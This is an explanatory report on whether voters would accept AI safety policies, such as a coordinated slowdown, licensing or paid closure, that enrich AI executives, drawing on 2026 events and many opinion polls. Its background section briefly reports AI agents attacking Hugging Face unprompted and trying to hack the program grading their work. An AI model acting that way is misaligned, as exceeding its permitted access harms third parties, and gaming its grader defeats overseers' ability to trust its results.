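# Would the public accept AI policies that make AI executives richer?

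## What the question means and where it came from

Some policies that could make AI safer would also make money for the people who run AI companies. A law that slows the whole industry may protect the firms already ahead. If a government pays a company to stop its work, the money goes to the shareholders, and the founders are usually among the largest of them. The question is whether voters would accept this for the sake of safety. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI, from climate policy, bank rescues and the psychology of profit.

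The question became practical in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down with the help of government rules, and the heads of several rivals agreed. Anthropic is one of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models; OpenAI and Google are others. Ten weeks after his request, Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such sale on record.

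### The proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed that AI had begun to help build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

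Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access. In Anthropic's version, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two depend on other companies and governments. Amodei stressed that pacing would let companies keep training models while taking the time to align them (make their actions match what people intend) and to have outsiders confirm it.

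The second step runs into competition law, because antitrust rules exist to prevent roughly this kind of agreement between rivals to hold back a product. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had raised this problem in June. Amodei responded by asking Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this as reassurance, but a suspicious reader could take it as an admission. Amodei knew such readers existed, because he mentioned in the same essay that his earlier calls for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, which is regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

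The four biggest AI companies backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported other reactions. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should take care of its own safety. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others use to train their models, saw no need for new laws. All of these executives, including the opponents, have a stake in the outcome.

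The idea had precedents. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. By the middle of that month, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States.

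On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed it up as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it a start. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and pacing. He still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also now wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into better ones.

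### The share sale and the founders' pledges

When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was about to go public. Three days later, Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the company could file that week, aiming to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. In the prospectus, which leaked at the end of the month, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk from AI is a risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Companies do not usually include such a risk in their warnings to investors.

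The sale took place on 19 November. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at $97.17, which made Anthropic worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, saw a contradiction in shareholders now pressing for profit from a technology that the company's own leaders call an existential threat. Altman said OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

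Anthropic's seven founders have made a voluntary, revocable pledge to give away 80% of their stock. Before the sale, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their combined holding at about $99 billion. Four days after the sale, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledge alone at $112 billion, which implies a holding of about $140 billion. If the founders gave everything they promised, they would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average.

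In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers displaced by AI. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the public would benefit from it but have no say in it.

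### An earlier request for rules

AI executives who asked for regulation already faced suspicion in 2023. In May of that year, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. He said the rules should spare smaller companies, but critics answered that OpenAI could afford a licence and many of its would-be competitors could not. When one senator asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he held no equity in OpenAI. Critics still accused him of seeking rules that would protect the company from competition, so the accusation evidently does not depend on how much stock an executive owns.

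Amodei met the same response two years later, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that the head of an established firm who calls for more regulation deserves scepticism by default, because regulation would leave Anthropic with less competition.

### How a policy could enrich AI executives

Policies seldom put money straight into an executive's account. The usual route is the share price. On the figures above, each 1% on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.4 billion to its founders together, or $280 million if they keep their pledge. At least six kinds of policy could move it, or pay shareholders in some other way:

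- A slowdown, meaning a deliberate delay in building more capable AI by agreement or by law, could freeze the order of the race. Companies behind the leaders lose the chance to catch up, while the leaders go on selling the models they have and may spend less on the next ones. David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, and the investor Bill Gurley have both pressed this point, as Olson noted.
- Costly licensing works through fixed costs. Suppose a licence takes $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with billions in revenue barely notices, a start-up never opens, and the survivors can charge more.
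- With paid closure, a government pays a company to shut down or to abandon a line of work. Shareholders will want at least what they expect to earn by carrying on, and for the whole of Anthropic the stock market put that at $1.75 trillion on the first day.
- A liability shield limits the right of injured people to sue. The company keeps what it would have spent on damages and insurance. Amodei has come out against this one: Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.
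- Subsidies, whether grants, tax credits or cheap electricity, lower a company's costs, and profits rise unless competition forces the company to pass the saving on to its customers. A grant for safety research does the same if the company would have paid for the research itself.
- When a government buys shares from existing owners, the owners get cash. When it buys newly issued shares, the company gets the cash, and the price may rise because investors expect the state to stand behind its investment. The public then owns something too, which is the idea behind proposals for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds company shares and pays or spends the returns for citizens.

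It is hard to establish whether any of these would enrich an executive, because the answer depends on the alternative. A slowdown might leave Amodei poorer than if he had won an unrestricted race, but richer than if he had lost one. Gavin Baker, a technology investor whom Olson quoted, thought Amodei was sincere and also thought his proposals would be good for his business in the long run. Amodei himself stressed the downside, calling six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

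The market reaction has been mixed. On the Monday after the September essay, share prices around the world dipped as investors wondered how a slowdown would affect growth. On 30 November, after news of the speed limit, Anthropic's own shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below $83 the week before, but it is compatible with the critics' view that caution is profitable.

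Voters judge a policy by their impression of who gains from it. This report uses "perceived enrichment" to mean the belief that a policy makes a company's owners or executives richer, whether or not it does. Perceived and actual enrichment can differ in either direction. A liability shield may be worth billions and sit in a clause that hardly anyone reads. A payment to a company that closes a laboratory would be front-page news, even if it only covered the company's losses. Public support can respond only to what people believe, so acceptance depends on perceived enrichment. Actual enrichment matters to the extent that journalists, rivals and politicians bring it to light.

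### Two kinds of fairness, and how surveys measure them

People may object to such a policy on grounds of distributive or procedural fairness. Distributive fairness is about whether people think a policy's benefits and burdens are fairly divided. Procedural fairness is about whether they think the right people make and enforce the policy in the right way. The complaint that a slowdown locks in the leaders' profits is about distribution. Nadella's complaint, that a handful of companies should not run the slowdown, is about procedure, and it would apply even if nobody profited. The founders' pledge and embedded evaluators each address only one of these concerns. The pledge changes who ends up with the money, while the evaluators change who checks the companies.

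Researchers have three main tools for finding out how much any of this affects public opinion. A poll asks a sample of people the same question and shows how many hold a view at that moment, under that wording. It cannot show why they hold it, and it is a poor guide to salience, or how much the issue matters to them when they vote. A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different texts. Suppose half the sample reads about a safety rule, and the other half reads the same text plus a sentence saying that the rule will raise the leading companies' profits. If support is ten points lower in the second group, the added sentence caused the drop, give or take sampling error. A conjoint experiment varies many features of a policy at once. People repeatedly choose between two policies whose features a computer has set at random, such as who enforces the rule, how long it delays new models,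 and whether the owners profit. If people choose the policies that enrich owners 44% of the time and the others 56%, then enrichment lowers the chance that a policy is chosen by 12 points on average, and researchers can compare that effect with the effect of every other feature.

Such numbers may overstate how much support a policy would lose, because researchers tell their subjects about the profits and people may not hear about them in ordinary life. Suppose that telling people lowers support by 12 points, but only half the public ever comes to believe that executives will gain. National support would then fall by about 6 points, if the belief affects everyone equally.

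A poll question's wording can affect the result as much as the policy it describes. "Pause", "slow down" and "pace" sound similar, but Amodei supports pacing and rejects a pause, so a poll that finds a majority for a pause shows support for something he opposes. Support will usually be higher when a question mentions no drawbacks than when it mentions slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. A question about "AI companies" may also get a different answer from one about "billionaires", even if the money goes to the same seven people.

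## The view that the public will refuse a policy that enriches AI executives

Three days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Olson concluded that swift oversight was unlikely because too few people trusted the AI companies. He was writing mostly about officials, investors and rival executives. If voters think the same way, they will refuse any safety policy that makes AI executives richer, however much they fear AI. The argument has four steps:

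1. Most people do not trust the executives who run AI companies.
2. When one of these executives asks for a rule, people suspect that he wants it for his own benefit. They suspect it more strongly once they learn that the rule would raise his company's profits.
3. Suspicion of the executive spreads to the rule. Some people decide that it is a sham and will not make them safer. Others think it might work, but resent having to make a billionaire richer in order to be safe.
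4. Fear of AI does not cancel the suspicion. Frightened people want protection, and a rule that looks like a gift to the companies does not look like protection.

The two reactions in step 3 need different remedies. People who think the rule is a sham might accept it if outsiders showed that it worked. That would not persuade people who resent the gain, because a rule that works still makes the billionaire richer.

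Two groups of critics make this case. One thinks the proposed rules would protect the leading companies from competition, and mostly wants fewer rules. The other thinks the companies should not write or enforce the rules, and wants the government to be tougher.

### The charge that a slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks of the White House shares Bill Gurley's worry that a slowdown would freeze the leading AI companies' advantage, and has repeatedly dismissed the push for AI rules as a classic case of regulatory capture. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported a related complaint that the freeze would come just as many smaller firms were trying to catch up.

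EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, suggested several other ways the leaders might gain. Limits on chip exports could hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A slowdown on the leaders' own terms might also put off stricter measures, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). And if progress was stalling anyway, safety would be a convenient excuse, though this fits poorly with 2026, when progress sped up.

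Supporters of open models have a more practical worry. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run the model and adapt it with their own data. American companies use open models to save money and to avoid depending on a frontier AI company that may later compete with them. Most of the best open models are Chinese. China would probably not join a voluntary slowdown, so the US government might restrict Chinese models, and their American users would then have to buy from the companies that had asked for the slowdown. Olson thought many businesses might revolt at that.

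These critics have interests of their own. Huang, who sells chips, and Nadella have both embraced open models. Sacks serves a president who rejected a slowdown for fear of losing to China. But the argument about a frozen lead can be correct whoever makes it, even if Amodei is sincere. Gavin Baker, an investor who thought Amodei both sincere and likely to profit, said, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". Proving Amodei's good faith would not answer Baker, because he objects to the result.

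### The charge that the industry would police itself

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, best represents the other group. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but he does not grant this of Altman or Musk. He objects that Amodei's worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", arguing that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale.

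Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would require all frontier companies to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would add a cost for its rivals but not for Anthropic. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

Karpf is particularly scathing about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. He answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose ruinous fines. He also questions who would pay the evaluators, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a similar salary, he argues, they would depend on money from people who have invested heavily in the company. If they earned a fifth of that, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic,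 since they would have the same skills and work in the same building. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in fraud.

METR, the evaluation group that Amodei named as a possible supplier of evaluators, has a similar problem. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Olson reported that skeptics in the industry also pointed to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic.

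In his second essay, Amodei calls for a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which partly answers Karpf but leaves open who would pay them. The proposal also would not satisfy Karpf's main demand, that the industry should not shape its own regulation at all. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

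So Karpf and Sacks could both use the phrase "regulatory capture" about the same essay, but only a voter persuaded by Sacks would want the rule dropped, as the four-step argument predicts. A voter persuaded by Karpf would want a harsher rule.

### What studies of capture have documented

The research on AI companies' influence over regulation gives more support to Karpf. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which companies can shape regulation to their benefit. The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. The two most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and "elusion of law", which means breaking antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

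The researchers also recorded the justifications for these practices, most often that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies use such arguments to remove or weaken rules. Sacks instead accuses Anthropic of wanting more rules, so many that its rivals can't afford to comply. That form of capture does occur in other industries, but it is not the main pattern here.

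Birhane and colleagues collected cases of influence from earlier reports. In one, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder and adviser at Mistral, France's leading AI company. In another, the European Union drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI with industry's participation, and weakened it at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. In a third, an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI found that journalists quoted corporate representatives far more than anyone else, and that nobody from civil society was among the 25 most quoted people or organisations.

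An earlier study by Kevin Wei and colleagues had similar findings. In 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda.

Neither study shows how much of AI policy the companies have captured. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure this, and a count from news articles depends on what journalists chose to cover. Still, voters have some grounds to suspect AI companies of bending the rules.

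### How much people distrust AI executives

The first step of the argument is the easiest to support. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a poll for the broadcaster CNBC, published in August 2026, of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. Pollsters asked about nine executives, using the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" A majority distrusted each one, from 65% for Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. The figure was 69% for Altman and 70% for Musk.

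Amodei did worse than Altman or Musk. About 75% of respondents distrusted him, according to Euronews (2026), and TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) put the share who trusted him at 24%, against 31% for Altman and 30% for Musk. His low score may partly reflect that he is much less famous than Musk. The "trust" and "don't trust" figures add up to about 100% for each executive, so almost no one was recorded as having no opinion, and respondents who had never heard of Amodei probably picked "don't trust". The poll also came out a month before his essay, so it doesn't measure reactions to the essay.

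Other polls find distrust among the wider public and in other countries. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses of every kind and found that 27% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. In Britain, three in five people dislike the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

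Answers to a general question about trust are weak evidence of whether people would accept a particular rule. YouGov (2026) asked Americans, in a question dated 13 November, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" A person might give these leaders a low rating because of lost jobs, noisy data centres or Musk's politics, and still support a safety rule that Amodei likes.

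A poll from September 2026 dealt more directly with who should be in charge. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that Democrats and Republicans among 1,502 registered voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few voters will choose billionaires over themselves, so this result was close to inevitable. Half of those polled thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had made a top target when he ran, unsuccessfully, for Congress. Bores had been promoting the same message, which was the headline of an article by Gioino (2026) the day before, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*.

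The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. This slightly weakens the pessimistic view, because people who care so little about AI will not look for the clause that enriches Anthropic. Somebody would have to tell them about it, and Sacks and Karpf are both trying to do that.

Some people are also directly hostile to AI profits. In a poll that Gizmodo covered in April 2026, 55% chose a statement that "tech companies should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and should pay for the American jobs it eliminates, nearly twice as many as chose a statement in favour of free-market profits. But the more popular statement combined a limit on profits with help for workers, so we can't tell which part people supported.

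### What people think the executives' motives are

The second step depends on people believing that executives ask for rules out of self-interest, and there is little evidence that they do. No 2026 poll seems to have asked the public why Amodei, Altman and Musk want a slowdown. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked a related question, whether AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". The positive statements that drew the most agreement were about practical uses, such as access to information and scientific research, so people can apparently find a company's product useful without thinking highly of its character.

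In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), the one survey that asked directly about motives, 56% of computer science professors at top American research universities called AI leaders "extremely disingenuous" or "somewhat disingenuous" in their calls for regulation. The professors knew the industry much better than most voters do, and they answered before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers.

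The word "disingenuous" is also ambiguous. A professor who picked it might have meant either that the executives wanted rules in order to hurt competitors, as Sacks believes, or that they did not want rules at all and would lobby against any effective ones. In the second case, the natural response is to pass the rules quickly, before the lobbying begins.

### Whether distrust lowers support for rules

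This ambiguity affects the whole argument. Step 3 assumes that people who distrust an executive will oppose a rule he supports. But people who think a company is greedy and reckless have a good reason to want the government to watch it, just as people who distrust meat packers have a good reason to want food inspection.

American opinion by party fits this second pattern, since Democrats trust most AI companies less than Republicans do and are more likely to want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 68% answered too little (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans), and 8% answered too much. The party difference in trust in AI companies was reported by Axios (2026). In Gallup's survey, Republicans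 were also the group with the most trust in businesses' use of AI, at 35%.

That comparison is weak because Democrats tend to favour regulating business whether or not they distrust it, so their distrust of AI companies may not be the cause. An older poll partly avoids this problem because it measured both opinions in the same people. The consumer group Public Citizen lists an August 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 72% preferred to slow AI down. Those figures add up to 154%, so at least 54% of voters must have held both opinions, and their distrust did not stop them from wanting a slowdown.

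In the same poll, only 56% of voters said they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, so at least 26% distrusted the executives and still did not back the agency. Some people trust neither the companies nor the government, so their distrust of the companies does not lead them to support regulation.

People also seem able to accept a warning from somebody they distrust. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April. Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. If that is typical, an executive can persuade people that there is a danger without persuading them that he should have a say in the remedy.

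Polls on self-regulation also support this view, at least when the alternative is attractive. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three quarters of 2,000 American adults preferred strong regulation, like that for medicines, to self-regulation by the industry. The institute campaigns for such rules. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's presentation of the same survey, shows AI companies fourth among the bodies that people thought should determine how AI develops. But opposition to self-regulation looks much weaker in Just Capital's (2026) survey. When asked who should monitor AI safety, 23% chose an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 18% chose a coalition of companies, and 20% were unsure.

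Amodei's essay provided a rough natural test. From 12 September onwards, people could read that the heads of the leading AI companies favoured a slower pace, and that critics thought they were doing it for money. If step 3 were strong and the accusation had reached the public, support for slowing down should have dropped sharply. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected four polls from the following weeks. In all four, a majority still thought AI was going too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. The lowest figure was 55%, in a CBS News poll from 16 to 18 September. The highest was 77%, in a Quinnipiac poll the week after, where the question was about slowing or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated".

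This is a weak test, because few people may have followed the dispute, and none of the four questions mentioned that executives might profit. If the Quinnipiac figure is right, learning about the profits would have to reduce support by 27 points to eliminate the majority, compared with 5 points if the CBS figure is right. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted to slow down or stop, against 68% of Democrats, but Trump had just come out against a slowdown, so Republicans' reluctance may have had little to do with Amodei.

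A slowdown may also increase public trust rather than require it first. In August, Just Capital found that 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Among people who use AI every day, 78% supported a pause or slowdown and 72% said a slowdown would increase their trust.

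People who distrust the executives also have other policies to choose from. Two days before Amodei published his essay, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill goes well beyond the pacing that Amodei wants. As long as a bill like this one is available, a voter who shares Karpf's suspicions can reject the executives' plan and still support AI safety policy. If the only rule before Congress enriched the executives, the same voter would have to decide whether that was worse than no rule.

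## The view that people want safety rules whoever profits from them

On a more optimistic view of the public, most voters would accept a safety rule that enriched AI executives if no other safety rule could pass Congress. They would judge it mainly by whether it protected them, and the companies' gains would bother them only a little.

People who hold this view usually compare AI to medicines. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first run trials that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Many small firms cannot afford this, so they sell their discoveries to large ones, which then face less competition. Americans complain about drug prices, but hardly anyone proposes lowering them by dropping the trials. Aircraft certification likewise protects Boeing and Airbus from new competitors, though passengers do not seem to object.

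One weakness of the comparison is that most passengers have never thought about how certification benefits Boeing. People who tolerate a gain they haven't noticed might not tolerate one that was widely reported. So the optimists need evidence about AI itself, and they have many polls to cite.

### Required tests and government standards

The fullest set of figures comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most of its questions asked people to choose between two approaches. In one, 65% said companies should have to submit their most advanced models for a government safety review before release, while 22% said companies should be free to decide for themselves. In another, 62% said the government should set safety standards and check that companies meet them, while 24% said the companies should do this.

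Majorities in both parties took the stricter side, with 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferring required review. Only half of voters under 35 preferred it. The institute also asked voters to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and light-touch oversight. The formal review was preferred by 68%, and light-touch oversight by 20%.

The questions about data centres are more revealing, because building them visibly gives the companies something they want. When the choice was between data centres with no special rules for AI and no new data centres in their community, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with "AI guardrails", support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to let the companies build. (The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area when it offered no alternative, about halfway between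 the two results.) If people mainly wanted to keep AI companies from making money, adding safety rules should not have reduced support for the ban so much.

Safety may not be the only reason voters accepted the data centre, though. In the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the guardrails could include job protections such as worker retraining, which may have persuaded some voters.

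The institute favours AI regulation and writes its own questions. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of them, and the results were similar. Because YouGov used the same wording, this shows that the institute's sample was sound but not that its questions were neutral. The institute's report also overstates Republican support a little. One chart's heading puts every oversight measure above 65% among Republicans, but the report's own figures are 62% for required review, 61% for government-led standards and 49% for shared international standards.

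Pollsters with no such cause get similar answers to broader questions. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), written for Fox News, reported that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (Verasight, 2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters and found that those who actually vote favoured regulation more than those who don't.

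### A slower pace

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64%, with only 8% saying AI was developing too slowly, from a poll of 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September. AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, ran the poll and recruits its respondents by random selection. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in the same poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

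A person can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it. CBS News came closer to asking whether people want that in its 16 to 18 September poll, where 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Anthony Salvanto and colleagues concluded that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults whether they supported "a temporary pause" in the development of AI that outperforms people at most tasks, to last until there were stricter rules. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour, more than half of them strongly, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

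Two months later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. That is slightly lower than the commercial firm's figure, so the majority for a pause is not a product of campaigners' polling.

The claim that both parties agree is weaker for the pace of AI than for testing. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. That summer, Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the lack of polarization on AI striking. But by late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Differences in the pollsters' samples and wording may explain part of the change. Between the two polls, however, Trump came out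 against a slowdown, and some Republicans probably followed him. AP-NORC still found the two parties about equally keen on keeping AI under human control.

### The slowdown that most people did not support

In March 2025, Short and Casper asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 possible AI policies (*Public Perspectives on AI Governance*, 2025). A majority supported every policy except slowing the overall pace of AI development, which got 38%.

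The sample was small, but sampling error on that figure is only about 5.5 points either way, too little for the true figure to be a majority. The choice of states doesn't explain the result either, since all three usually vote Democratic and Democrats are keener on a slowdown than Republicans. The public was also already aware of the subject. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development".

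Support for a slowdown was 71% in 2023, 38% in March 2025 and 67% in August 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from what the questions proposed. Verasight asked about a temporary pause, recommended by "some experts", that would end once regulations were in place and would apply only to systems that outperform humans at most tasks. Slowing the overall pace of AI sounds indefinite, and as if it would also delay products such as better tumour scanners.

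The 2023 figure has a different problem, which is that people tend to agree with a statement that a pollster puts to them, especially if they have never thought about the subject. In the same survey only 49% said AI development was too fast, so roughly a fifth of the public apparently wanted the government to slow down something they had not called too fast. A question that makes people choose between two policies avoids this problem.

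Support for a slowdown also depends on what other policies are available. Short and Casper's respondents had 17 more specific policies to support, and somebody who has just approved a dozen of them may see little need for a slowdown as well. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, the ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. As the institute itself suggested, the first result seems to reflect opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than a desire for a ban.

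| Measure | Support | Opposed, or chose the alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | 91% | not reported | *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* |
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory safety standards, against no regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Safety tests before release, required by law | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute |
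| A pause on AI that outperforms humans, until rules exist | 67% | 16% | Verasight |
| Required review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% | AI Policy Institute |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | AI Policy Institute |
| Slowing the overall pace of AI | 38% | not reported | *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, against safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |

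The policies differ in how likely they are to enrich anyone. Labeling fake videos is worth very little to Anthropic. Sacks and Gurley think a general slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage, and support for a slowdown is also among the most sensitive to how the pollster describes the measure.

### Polls that name a cost but no winner

One objection to all these figures is that people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. Fathom's *AI Governance* makes this complaint about AI polls in general, arguing that people reveal what they really want only when they have to give something up. The AI Policy Institute's main questions are open to this objection. Its report describes them as presenting regulation together with the counterargument, but neither the question on required review nor the one comparing safety standards with no regulation includes a counterargument.

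Other questions do mention the drawbacks of safety rules, and support mostly holds up. When the institute warned voters that a formal safety review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, 65% still supported it and 19% were opposed. Some people worry more about competition with China. After a warning that China might race ahead without restrictions, only 55% supported shared international standards, including only 49% of Republicans. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), written for Fox News in December 2025, found that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

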